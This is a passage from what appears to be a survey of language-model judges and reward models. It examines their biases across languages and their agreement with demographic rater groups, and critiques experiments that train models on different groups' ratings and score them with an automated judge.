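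Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had judges score answers one at a time, using questions and answers from RewardBench and professional human translations of them into 22 other languages. Four chat models rated each answer from 1 to 5, and four reward models gave it a numerical score. The chat models' average ratings for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored near the top with nearly every judge, and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. Among the reward models, languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.81).

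The usual test of a judge, whether it ranks the better of two answers first, does not detect the shift, because when both answers are in Ukrainian, both scores rise and the order stays the same. The shift appears when one cut-off applies to every language. One Llama-based reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but at a single cut-off it accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. For example, a bad answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

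*Fairness or Fluency?* had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 57 subjects, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. A judge favours English if it is right more often when the correct answer is in English. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English, but they differed when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model built for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the language of the question.

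So judges give lower-resource languages higher scores when they score one answer at a time, but often favour them less when they compare two. This difference in method may explain the conflicting results. In the first study, the chat models' instructions were in the same language as the answer, so a judge had nothing in English to compare it with. But the difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several earlier studies in which judges scoring one answer at a time gave lower scores to lower-resource languages. It is therefore still unclear which languages a judge favours, even within a single method.

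Some evidence suggests that culture makes the problem worse. A separate test in *Fairness or Fluency?* measured how much accuracy judges lost outside English when both answers were in the same language. The loss was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics, with the largest gaps in psychology, business and economics and the smallest in mathematics and engineering. Because both answers were in the same language, the test did not measure whether judges prefer English answers more on some subjects than others. Wording may also matter as much as culture, since an equation looks much the same in Swahili as in English.

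Both studies tested whether judges favour text that is predictable to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was modest, between −0.3 and −0.4. In a closer analysis of M-Prometheus, an English answer did better against a Chinese answer than against another English answer, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

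Zhou, Resck and colleagues found the reverse relationship when they compared languages. The more surprising a language's text was to a reward model's base model, the higher its average score (a rank correlation of 0.81). They suggest that judges give higher scores in languages where they are less certain what good writing looks like. Their measure adds up the surprise over a whole answer, so it partly reflects the number of tokens, and models split less familiar languages into more tokens. Three other measures of uncertainty gave weaker correlations in the same direction. But within a single language, the more surprising chat answers usually scored lower. For every reward model, adding the language to the analysis also improved the prediction of scores after accounting for surprise. In both studies, predictability is only part of the explanation.

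The effect of language on a judge's scores matters for models trained on different raters mainly when the rater groups speak different languages. If one model answers in Hindi and the other in English, the difference between their scores will mix the effect of the language with the effect of the values. If both answer in English, a shift that affects all English answers equally cancels out.

### From edited texts to trained models

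The experiments show that a judge's leanings can affect its scores. The evidence is strongest for agreement with a claim, where the Anvik test ruled out truth as the cause. The experiments do not give a value of λ that a researcher could apply to another comparison. The same judge can mark down a harmful conclusion heavily in an essay and lightly in a debate, and the same label can lower agreement on Taiwan and raise it slightly on Gaza. A researcher would have to measure the leaning with the same judge, prompt and subject matter as the comparison being studied.

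None of the experiments compares models trained on different groups' ratings, and several use far cruder edits than such training is likely to produce. Changing "can" to "cannot" reverses a claim, whereas copies trained on two groups' ratings may both tell the woman to talk to her parents and differ only in how much weight they give to the parents' consent. A judge might ignore such a small difference, or it might react slightly on prompt after prompt, which is enough to decide which model wins, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

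## Which groups of people the judges agree with

Researchers have people of known background rate the same texts as the judge, then measure the judge's agreement with each group, because controlled edits can reveal that a judge has a leaning but not which people share it. Lee and colleagues used the same approach with pictures from two cultures.

### Measuring agreement group by group

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of ratings on which the judge and a person choose the same label. Suppose two judges label texts that people from three groups have also rated, and group X gave most of the ratings.

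| Raters | Number of ratings | Agreement with judge 1 | Agreement with judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 800 | 88% | 80% |
| Group Y | 150 | 60% | 80% |
| Group Z | 50 | 40% | 80% |
| All ratings together | 1,000 | 81.4% | 80% |
| Average of the three groups | | 62.7% | 80% |

Someone who sees only the figure for all ratings would choose judge 1, although it disagrees with group Z more often than it agrees. If every group counts equally, judge 2 scores much higher.

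Percentage agreement is also misleading when people give almost everything the same label. Many studies therefore report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Correlations ignore constant errors, so a judge that scores every text one point too high can still have a correlation of 1 with the raters.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) contains an example of each problem. It compares Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for 1,238 answers with those of one Igbo annotator, on four criteria. On one criterion, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 but were identical for only 22% of answers, because Gemini averaged 1.56 and the annotator 0.77. On another, the scores were identical for 60% of answers, but kappa was only 0.11. The annotator gave nearly every answer a zero, while Gemini averaged 0.57.

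### An early test with too few raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) was an early test of how closely language-model judges agree with different groups of people about chatbot safety. It used DICES, a collection of 350 conversations with the LaMDA chatbot on sensitive topics. In DICES, 112 Americans from ten groups, defined by race and gender, had rated the last reply in every conversation as safe or unsafe. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who called a reply unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen raters.

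To test for differences between groups, Movva and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated GPT-4's correlation with each group. No group's real correlation fell outside the range that covered 99% of the shuffles, so the test did not show that GPT-4 agreed with any group more or less than with a random set of raters of the same size. But the ranges were wide. For Latina women the range was 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4 could have agreed with them noticeably less than with other people without the test detecting it. The researchers conclude that the dataset is too small to settle the question, although it is large enough to show that the groups themselves rate safety differently.

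GPT-4 could not predict those differences either. When the researchers asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, its answers had almost no correlation with the correct answers.

GPT-4 called 27 replies safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of those conversations the user had asked for advice. One user admitted to cheating on their wife and asked what to do, and the chatbot recommended "open and honest communication". GPT-4 rated the reply completely safe, but 77% of raters called it unsafe. Movva and colleagues interpret this as a difference in values about whether a chatbot should give such advice.

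Some of the disagreement may come from raters misreading the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that raters in this dataset mistakenly labelled whole conversations instead of the last reply, so some of the 77% may have been condemning the adultery rather than the reply. The same study also found systematic differences between demographic groups in what they treat as unsafe, so misreading is unlikely to be the only source of disagreement.

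### Three tasks and 23 judges

Most early studies used a single dataset, and *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) points out that their findings about which groups judges agree with contradict each other. Occhipinti and colleagues used ratings of how polite a workplace email is, how intimate a tweet is, and how offensive a Reddit comment is. In all, 971 people had given 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, about six per text.

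The judges were 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, and eleven were base versions of the same models. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the five points on the scale with each group's ratings. They scored each comparison using the alignment measure that Elle used for opinion polls, on which 1 is a perfect match.

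With no demographic information in the prompt, the instruction-tuned judges' agreement scores were on average 0.047 higher with white annotators than with Black annotators. This gap is equivalent to moving 19% of a judge's probability one rating point further from the Black annotators' ratings. The judges matched men and women about equally well. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) had reported a similar pattern for two commercial models, which were furthest from Black annotators and showed no effect of gender.

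Overall, the judges best matched college-educated annotators, but the result depends on the task. On politeness, all twelve instruction-tuned judges best matched college-educated annotators, but on offensiveness nine of the twelve best matched people with no more than a high-school education. This difference reduces the apparent conflict between the overall finding and Elle's audit, in which reward models best matched Americans with less schooling.

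Some of the racial gap comes from the way the score works. Five people's ratings of a text usually cover several points on the scale, so a judge can match them more easily than one person's rating. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned judge still agreed more with white annotators. The direction of the gap is therefore better established than its size.

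### Telling a judge to answer as a member of a group

To bring GPT-4's ratings closer to a particular group's, Movva and colleagues added a profile to the prompt, such as "you are a Black woman", and asked the model to answer accordingly. It usually gave the same rating as before, and the ratings that did change were no closer to the group's. Elle found similarly small effects with reward models.

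Occhipinti and colleagues tested profiles with one or two traits. In the base models, a profile improved the match with every group. In the instruction-tuned models, which people normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Profiles moved these judges slightly closer to white annotators and to men. They moved them further from women, Asian annotators and, most of all, Black annotators (by 0.033). The largest loss was 0.087, for Black women on offensiveness. Larger models were no better at adopting a profile, and a differently worded prompt made the results worse for all groups.

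The table shows how much each group's average rating differs from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned judges' ratings.

| Profile | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: judges' shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: judges' shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
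| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Occhipinti and colleagues argue that a profile pushes all of a judge's ratings up or down, which helps only if it corrects ratings that were already too low or too high. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the worse the judge matched the group (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, higher ratings improved the match (+0.75) because the judges' ratings without a profile were far too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people.

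On politeness, only 5 of the 11 profiles moved ratings in the direction that the group differs from the average. Several of the 11 groups barely differ from the average, so the direction is partly due to chance. But among the six groups that differ by more than 0.01, the instruction-tuned judges moved in the right direction for only two, Black annotators and Black men.

The judges did better on offensiveness than the alignment scores suggest. Here too, six profiles describe groups whose ratings differ from the average by more than 0.01, and the judges moved in the right direction for five of them. For Black men, the judges raised their ratings by 0.063, almost exactly the real difference of 0.061, yet they matched Black men's ratings less closely than they had without the profile. This can happen when a judge already rates comments as too offensive. For example, if Black men average 0.36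 and the judge starts at 0.40, adding a correct 0.06 takes it to 0.46 and more than doubles its error. A worse match therefore does not prove that the judge is wrong about how the group differs from the average. The profile for women is better evidence of a stereotype, because the judges raised their ratings by 0.039 even though women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's.

Describing a detailed fictional person to a model brings its ratings no closer to those of real people than listing only demographic traits. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) gave models eight detailed personas and compared their ratings with those of real annotators. In one test on abusive conversations, only two of the eight personas produced ratings that resembled any real annotator's, and both personas were white women.

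### Rankings that change with the rater's age

Petrova and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether groups would rank whole models differently, which ratings of single texts do not show. They used conversations with 28 chatbots and recruited samples of similar size from 22 groups in the United States and Britain. Their statistical model gives each chatbot an overall score, then adds separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. These adjustments keep a preference common among young people from being attributed to Democrats simply because many Democrats are young.

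As the first section reported, raters' age changed a chatbot's rank about twice as much as their politics or ethnicity did. Some of that movement may be noise, because many lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change could move one several places. The top rank was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best overall and came first among the older groups in both countries.

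The study did not compare these rankings with those of an automated judge. GPT-4.1 described the conversations afterwards and GPT-4o mini flagged careless participants, but neither ranked the chatbots. Still, no single ranking from a judge could match every group. Young Americans ranked one Mistral model first and older Britons ranked it tenth, so any place a judge gave it would differ from one group's ranking by at least five places.

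People declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked to choose an overall winner. A judge that must name a winner on trust would therefore often pick one where people saw a tie. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the raters, so they have an interest in showing that human samples matter.

### Raters outside the United States and Europe

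The evidence from other countries is newer and mostly comes from a handful of raters. For *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025), three Nigerians and three Indians gave new safety labels to 1,095 short English dialogues from a dataset that the paper describes as Western. GPT-4o's labels had an F1 score of 0.71 against the original labels, 0.67 against the Nigerian majority and 0.60 against the Indian majority, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper concludes that GPT-4o is mostly aligned with Western culture.

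Their other figures weaken that conclusion. On the phi coefficient, a correlation for labels with two possible values, GPT-4o agreed about equally well with the original labels (0.43) and the Nigerians (0.42), and less with the Indians (0.34). It also agreed with both countries' raters better than the original labels did (0.33 and 0.22). The original labels also don't purely reflect Western opinion, because automatic classifiers labeled two of the five categories, which contain just over half of the dialogues.

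The new raters were much stricter. At least three of the six called the reply unsafe in 959 dialogues, compared with 501 in the original labels. They often objected to chatbots giving health advice, even when the chatbot said it was unsure. But the Americans in DICES also objected to advice that GPT-4 accepted, so the difference may be more between people and judges than between cultures.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.5, on AI-generated stories about five African communities. For the Hausa, the five judges' scores correlated with community members' scores at 0.67 to 0.80. For the AmaXhosa, no judge had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. The Xichangana raters gave the stories an average score of 24.5, while the judges' averages ranged from 60 to 69. Unlike the judges, these raters agreed that nearly all the stories were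 poor, though they disagreed about which were worst (their agreement was only 0.33).

Judges in these studies often give scores that are too high. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small judges rated texts adapted for Indian readers as more culturally relevant than five human evaluators did. The Igbo study found the same, as did Lee and colleagues with pictures. If a judge overrates two models equally, the comparison between them is unaffected. But a judge that cannot detect a culturally poor story will also fail to give a higher score to a model trained on its raters' judgments to write a better one, so the comparison will understate what those raters contributed.

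*IndicSafe* (2026) is an exception. On a sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4o's safety labels agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.64) with those of 18 annotators who spoke English and at least one Indic language. The annotators followed detailed guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's prompt and gave definitions and examples of each label. This probably left less room for anyone's values to affect the labels, but it can't fully explain the agreement, since Ajayi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the raters' definitions.

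### When members of a group disagree

All of these studies treat each demographic group as if it had a single view. Critics object, with good evidence, that people within a group disagree too much for that. In DICES, GPT-4's agreement with individual raters varied about as much among raters of the same race and gender as among raters in general. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), the source of the politeness and offensiveness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, reports an agreement of only 0.29 among its annotators, where 1 is perfect. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite research in which a person's earlier ratings or stated values predicted their new ratings better than demographic traits did.

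How much a country's raters appear to agree with each other depends on the study. Among the 12 cultures in *CuBEs* (2026), agreement was highest among Nigerians (0.54) and lowest among Indians (0.13). Ajayi and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.19 for Nigerians and 0.42 for Indians. *GRASP* (2023) offers a way to test whether a group has a shared perspective. This would be a sensible check before reporting how much a judge agrees with that group.

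If the objection is right, claims about individuals are unjustified, because a judge that matches the average woman may match a particular woman badly. There is also much less reason to put demographic profiles in prompts, since a profile contains little information about how any one person would rate a text.

The objection does not rule out differences between group averages. Although agreement in the offensiveness ratings was low, Black annotators rated comments an average of 0.29 points higher than white annotators on the five-point scale, after adjustment for age, gender and education. Preference training on a group's pooled ratings uses averages of this kind.

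Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the answer that leaves the marriage decision to the daughter. Someone who guessed a person's group from that preference would be right only 55% of the time. But a reward model fitted to the first group would score that answer 0.2 log-odds above the other answer, and one fitted to the second group would score it 0.2 below. Models trained on those rewards would move in opposite directions on every prompt of this kind. A judge's leaning could then determine which model it rates higher, even though the two groups overlap almost completely.

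The studies in this section do not show that this happens, because none of the researchers trained models on the groups' ratings. The objection also suggests that such an experiment should group raters by a shared opinion, for instance on whether parents should have a say in a marriage, rather than by age or race. Those raters would probably agree with each other more, so models trained on their ratings would differ more clearly in values, and a judge's leaning would be easier to detect.

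## Experiments that trained models on different rater groups and let a judge score them

A few researchers have trained copies of a model on different people's ratings and had a language-model judge score the copies, so their conclusions depend on the judge. Ali and colleagues compared models trained on ratings from liberals and conservatives, white and Black raters, and women and men. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared training on ratings from a panel balanced to match the US population with training on ratings from the larger pool the panel came from. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on everyone's pooled ratings with training that adapts to each person's ratings, and had both people and a language model rank the results.

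| Study | Ratings compared | Judge | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Liberal and conservative, white and Black, female and male | GPT-4o mini | Two experts scored 50 answers and agreed with the judge 85% of the time |
| Sana and colleagues | Panel balanced to US demographics, American sample, full pool | GPT-5.2 | The same judge ranked each set of answers five times |
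| Kirk and colleagues (rankings) | Pooled and individual | GPT-4o, playing each participant | The participants ranked the same models themselves |
| Kirk and colleagues (traits such as flattery) | Pooled and individual | GPT-5.4 | The same judge scored the answers again |

Only Kirk and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts with those of people whose ratings had trained the models.

### The stricter group's model scored better

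Ali and colleagues' raters read answers about gender from a model with no safety filtering. The model received either no special instruction or an instruction to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on promoting equality. Each of the 1,095 raters scored five answers on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The qualities included toxicity and emotional awareness, defined as the ability to identify and consider the user's emotions.

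The researchers then used DPO to train copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the copies' new answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and marking emotional awareness as absent (0) or present (1).

| Raters compared | Quality | Judge's score for the first group's copy minus the second's | How the groups had rated the original answers |
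|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher rating |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | Black raters had 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating |
| Female and male | Toxicity | −0.035 | Men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher rating |

The 0.049 means that the judge found emotional awareness in about five more of every 100 answers from the copy trained on liberals' ratings. That difference is more than half of the 0.083 increase from training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings. The gender gap is a smaller share of the 0.242 drop in toxicity score from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

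Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the copy trained on their ratings scored lower. These results are compatible because the ratings were for the original answers, which came from the same set for every group, while the judge scored new answers from the trained copies. In all three comparisons, the copy trained on the stricter group's ratings got the better score. Stricter raters may have taught better behaviour, lenient ratings may have given a copy less to learn from, or the judge's own standard may be closer to the stricter group's.

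Ali and colleagues stress that the effects were consistent across the seven models. The effects are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the consistency doesn't help choose between the explanations. All seven models were trained on ratings from the same people and scored by the same judge, so a leaning in the judge would have appeared seven times. The p-values (0.010, 0.001 and 0.002) also don't account for uncertainty about which people happened to take part. Only 138 Black raters took part, so the ethnic comparison used at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group.

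### Whether the raters taught different behaviour

The copies probably did behave differently. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested whether DPO picks up biases that raters share, using planted biases and human raters' real preferences for length and formatting. The trained models learned the bias in every setting. If conservatives share a view of what emotional awareness looks like, a model trained on their ratings probably learns some of it.

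One group's ratings are also unlikely to have simply damaged the model. Ali and colleagues gave the copies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores of the two copies in each comparison differed by less than one percentage point, averaged over the seven models.

Even a real difference in scores could reflect something other than emotional awareness, such as length. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the copies trained on people's preferences wrote first replies about 71 characters longer than the other models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would choose a reply by 1.57. Ali and colleagues did not adjust the pooled scores for length, so if the copy trained on liberals' ratings wrote longer answers, that could explain some of its advantage.

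### Less to learn from lenient raters

DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher, so a lenient group that adds a point to every score produces the same preferences. But scores cannot go above 5, so leniency can also create ties. For example, if a strict group gives three answers a 2, a 3 and a 4, all three pairs are usable. A group that is two points more lenient would give them a 4, a 5 and a 5, which leaves one tie and two usable pairs. The same number of ratings from each group can therefore produce different numbers of usable pairs.

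Their experiment with rating scales suggests that such losses matter. When they reduced the five-point toxicity ratings to two categories, training lowered toxicity by 0.198 instead of 0.242. That difference of 0.044 is larger than the 0.035 gap between the women's and men's copies. Men saw less toxicity in the answers, so more of their ratings may have been at the bottom of the scale, which alone could explain why their copy improved less.

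A weaker signal explains the other two comparisons less well, because it should also shrink the training's other benefits. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.15. The copies trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differ in emotional awareness by more than half the gain from training on everyone's ratings. If a weaker signal were the only cause, the conservatives' copy should have scored about 0.08 higher on toxicity than the liberals' copy.

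Ali and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity between those copies (p = 0.50), or between the copies trained on white and Black raters' ratings (p = 0.88). Yet in the gender comparison, a gap of 0.035 was significant. This test is rough because the two effects may not shrink in proportion, but it suggests that a weak signal is not the main cause of the gaps in emotional awareness.

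Noisy ratings would weaken the signal too, but the evidence on noise is mixed. When rating toxicity, conservatives agreed with each other less than liberals did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.39), which fits the lower score of the copy trained on their ratings. But Black raters agreed with each other more than white raters did (0.44 compared with 0.35), and their copy also scored lower. Agreement was the same among women as among men.

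### Whose idea of emotional awareness

The original answers differed in values as well as in tone, because the researchers had asked for a Republican perspective in some and a focus on equality in others. A conservative rater might find an answer that respects traditional roles considerate, while a liberal rater finds it dismissive. Each group's copy would then learn a different standard for a considerate answer. GPT-4o mini scores both copies by its own standard, and if that is closer to the liberals', their copy will score higher even if each copy meets its own raters' standard equally well.

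Earlier evidence makes such a leaning plausible for two of the three comparisons. Language models' answers to political questionnaires tend to fall left of centre, and the judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested agreed more with white annotators than with Black ones. The same judges agreed about equally with men and women, so there is less reason to expect a leaning toward women's ratings.

The wording of the toxicity prompt could have created a leaning in the judge. The prompt described GPT-4o mini as a "fairness and safety researcher". The raters' definition of toxicity listed attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups alongside rudeness and threats, while the judge's definition added the word "especially" before those groups. Both changes direct the judge's attention to sexism. Women had also rated the original answers as more stereotyped than men had, so a model trained on women's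 ratings may avoid what the prompt emphasised.

The lack of toxicity gaps is also evidence against a general preference for liberal-sounding answers. With such a preference, GPT-4o mini should have given the model trained on liberals' ratings a lower toxicity score as well as a higher emotional awareness score. Any leaning would therefore have to be specific to how the judge assesses emotional awareness.

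Researchers could test for this leaning without training another model by having GPT-4o mini score the 1,761 original answers, which people from every group have already rated. If it ranked them for emotional awareness much as liberals did and unlike conservatives, its leaning would be a serious possible explanation for the difference in scores. If it matched both groups equally well, there would be a stronger case that the trained models really behave differently.

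### What 50 checked answers can show

Ali and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o mini, against two human experts, who scored 50 randomly chosen answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. The experts' scores agreed with the judge's 85% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that their evaluation is reliable.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of agreement. If we treat the 85% as a single proportion, the 95% confidence interval is:

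0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) = 0.85 ± 0.10

The true rate could therefore be from about 75% to 95%. Counting each expert's score on each quality separately would give 200 judgments and a narrower interval, but those judgments are not independent. The average also combines two kinds of score, so agreement on emotional awareness alone could be higher or lower than 85%.

The larger problem is that an agreement rate does not show the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the liberals' and conservatives' copies are equally emotionally aware, and the judge is wrong about 15 of every 100 answers from each. If it is too generous as often as it is too harsh with both copies, the errors cancel out and the copies get the same score. If all 15 errors on the liberals' copy are too generous, while those on the conservatives' copy still cancel out, the liberals' copy scores 15 points higher, three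 times the gap that Ali and colleagues found.

A far milder imbalance would produce the entire gap of 4.9 points. It would be enough if 58% of the judge's errors about the liberals' copy were generous and 58% of those about the conservatives' copy were harsh. Fifty checked answers would contain only seven or eight errors, too few to reveal such a pattern. A researcher would need to check roughly 1,000 answers to have an even chance of detecting it. Even if the judge were right 95% of the time, errors split about three to one in the same directions would produce the gap.

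This arithmetic shows only that a leaning could have produced the result. The judge's errors may well have been balanced, which would make its scores noisy but unbiased.

Average agreement can also hide large differences between the models being judged. In *CultureSynth* (2025), which used questions about culture, the judges ChatGPT-4o-Latest and Qwen3-32B agreed on 98% of verdicts about Llama-3.2-3B but only 70% of those about GPT-4o mini. Agreement was highest for the smallest models, probably because they clearly lost to the model they were compared with. Agreement may therefore be below average for closely matched copies. Ali and colleagues' study had 42 copies, one for each combination of six rater groups and seven base models, so even if all 50 checked answers had come from these copies, there would have been only about one for each.

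The choice of experts also matters, since two people cannot represent six groups. For *CuBEs*, researchers recruited at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures to check their judges, on 372 tasks in all. A similar check here would have asked liberals and conservatives to score the same new answers, then measured how far the judge's scores for each copy of the model differed from each group's scores.

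### A panel balanced like the United States

Sana and colleagues used PRISM, the collection of conversations and ratings that Elle also drew on. Its raters are not a representative sample of any one country. To correct for this, the researchers used sortition, a method for selecting citizens' assemblies by lottery while meeting quotas. Their quotas matched US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, but not on politics. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 people.

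They used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's ratings and another on ratings from the full pool of 1,394 people. A third copy used the full pool but weighted each rater by their chance of selection for a panel. A fourth used ratings from a sample of 230 Americans that PRISM's creators had already marked as representative.

Sana and colleagues compared the copies against a list of 75 rules for AI behaviour from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 Americans had proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the answers from the four copies and the untrained model five times for each question, with the answers in a new order each time.

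| Model trained on | Raters | Pairs of answers | Passes over the data | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 0.38 |
| American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 0.10 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | −0.07 |
| Nothing further | None | None | None | −0.43 |

The copy trained on the balanced panel's ratings beat the one trained on the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons and the one trained on the American sample's in 57.6%. The weighted copy beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%. The ranking was the same for smaller Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

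### Agreement with itself and the public's rules

As evidence that the judge is reliable, Sana and colleagues report an average Kendall's tau of 0.776 between the five rankings of each question's five answers. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs on average.

The researchers call this "inter-judge" agreement, but all five rankings came from GPT-5.2. The agreement figure means that the model's rankings mostly stayed the same when the answers were reshuffled. Each position received between 17.9% and 22.4% of the first places, close to the 20% expected from a judge with no position bias. This is good evidence against position bias, but it does not rule out a cultural or political leaning, because a judge with such a leaning can be just as consistent as a fair one.

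The public list of rules solves part of the problem. If a researcher only asks a judge which answer is better, the judge sets the standard. Here, neither the judge nor the PRISM raters whose ratings trained the copies had written the rules. If GPT-5.2 applied the rules faithfully, a win means that the copy's answers better follow rules that a broad sample of Americans chose.

But GPT-5.2 interpreted the rules both when it wrote the test questions and when it scored the answers. For example, a model might interpret a rule that an AI should respect people's choices as a rule about individual independence. It might then write a question like the one about the woman whose parents oppose her marriage, and reward the answer that leaves the decision to her. The Americans who voted for the rule may have thought that respecting her choices includes taking her family ties seriously. If a different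 model or a group of people had written the questions, the same interpretation would have been less likely to shape both the test and the scoring.

Even so, a leaning is unlikely to explain all of the main result. To raise a win rate from 50% to 61.8%, a leaning would have to add an average of 0.48 to the log-odds across all questions, more than the 0.4 in the earlier worked example, where only half the prompts were contested. A leaning could much more easily explain the weighted copy's win rate of 52.0%, because an average of 0.08 would produce it. A preference for length could also produce it, since the longer answer won 53.7% of all comparisons in this study.

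### Whether balance is what made the difference

The judge can't fully explain the result, but that doesn't establish that a representative panel made the better model. Of the panel's 145 members, 56 were in PRISM's US group, 27 were in the British group, and 62 were from elsewhere. The panel resembled Americans in age, religion and the other quotas, but most of its members took part from outside the United States. Sana and colleagues acknowledge this as a compromise to make the panel large enough.

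The compromise makes the comparison with the American sample puzzling. If the test measures closeness to American values, one might expect 230 Americans chosen to be representative to do better than a panel with only 56 of them. The researchers suggest that their lottery gives people with rare combinations of traits a fairer chance of being included. But the panel's copy was also trained differently, with each member given equal influence regardless of how many comparisons they had made.

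Copies trained on less data also saw each pair more often, because all the copies received the same number of training updates. The numbers of passes over the data in the table, calculated from the published figures, follow nearly the same order as the scores. There were 20 passes for the balanced panel, 12 for the American sample and 2 for the full pool.

Sana and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the smaller datasets had changed the model more. They retrained the panel's and American sample's copies for fewer steps, until all the copies had moved about equally far from the original model. The order of the copies stayed the same, and the gaps between them shrank slightly. This is useful evidence, but the shortened training still went over the panel's data about 12 times.

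The weighted copy is the most telling comparison because Sana and colleagues prove that its training objective equals the average of the objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If balance were the main benefit, the weighted copy should have gained much of it. It beat the full pool's copy by only 52.0% to 48.0%, while the copy trained on the one panel they drew won by 61.8% to 38.2%. Some difference is possible because the equality applies to the objective and not to the finished models. But much of the panel's advantage may come from its particular members or from repeated training on less data.

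Training a copy of the model on ratings from 145 people drawn at random, without quotas, would help show whether the quotas caused the balanced panel's higher score. If that copy also scored well above the one trained on the full pool, the quotas would have little to do with the result. Training copies on several different balanced panels would show how much the score depends on which people happen to be drawn.

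### People and their simulated counterparts

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the second on the pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an added component that learned each person's preferences. The fourth received a description of the person in its prompt. The experiment shows how well a judge can substitute for people when the models differ mainly in whose preferences they learned, though it did not compare demographic groups.

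GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographic details and their own account of their values. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

| | Participants | GPT-4o, reading their conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranked highest overall | Personalised | Pooled | Personalised |
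| Agreement with the person's ranking (tau) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Picked the person's favourite | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The participants' agreement figures compare each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings. Because people are not perfectly consistent, their agreement with themselves is a realistic upper limit for the judge. A random guess at a person's favourite would be right 25% of the time.

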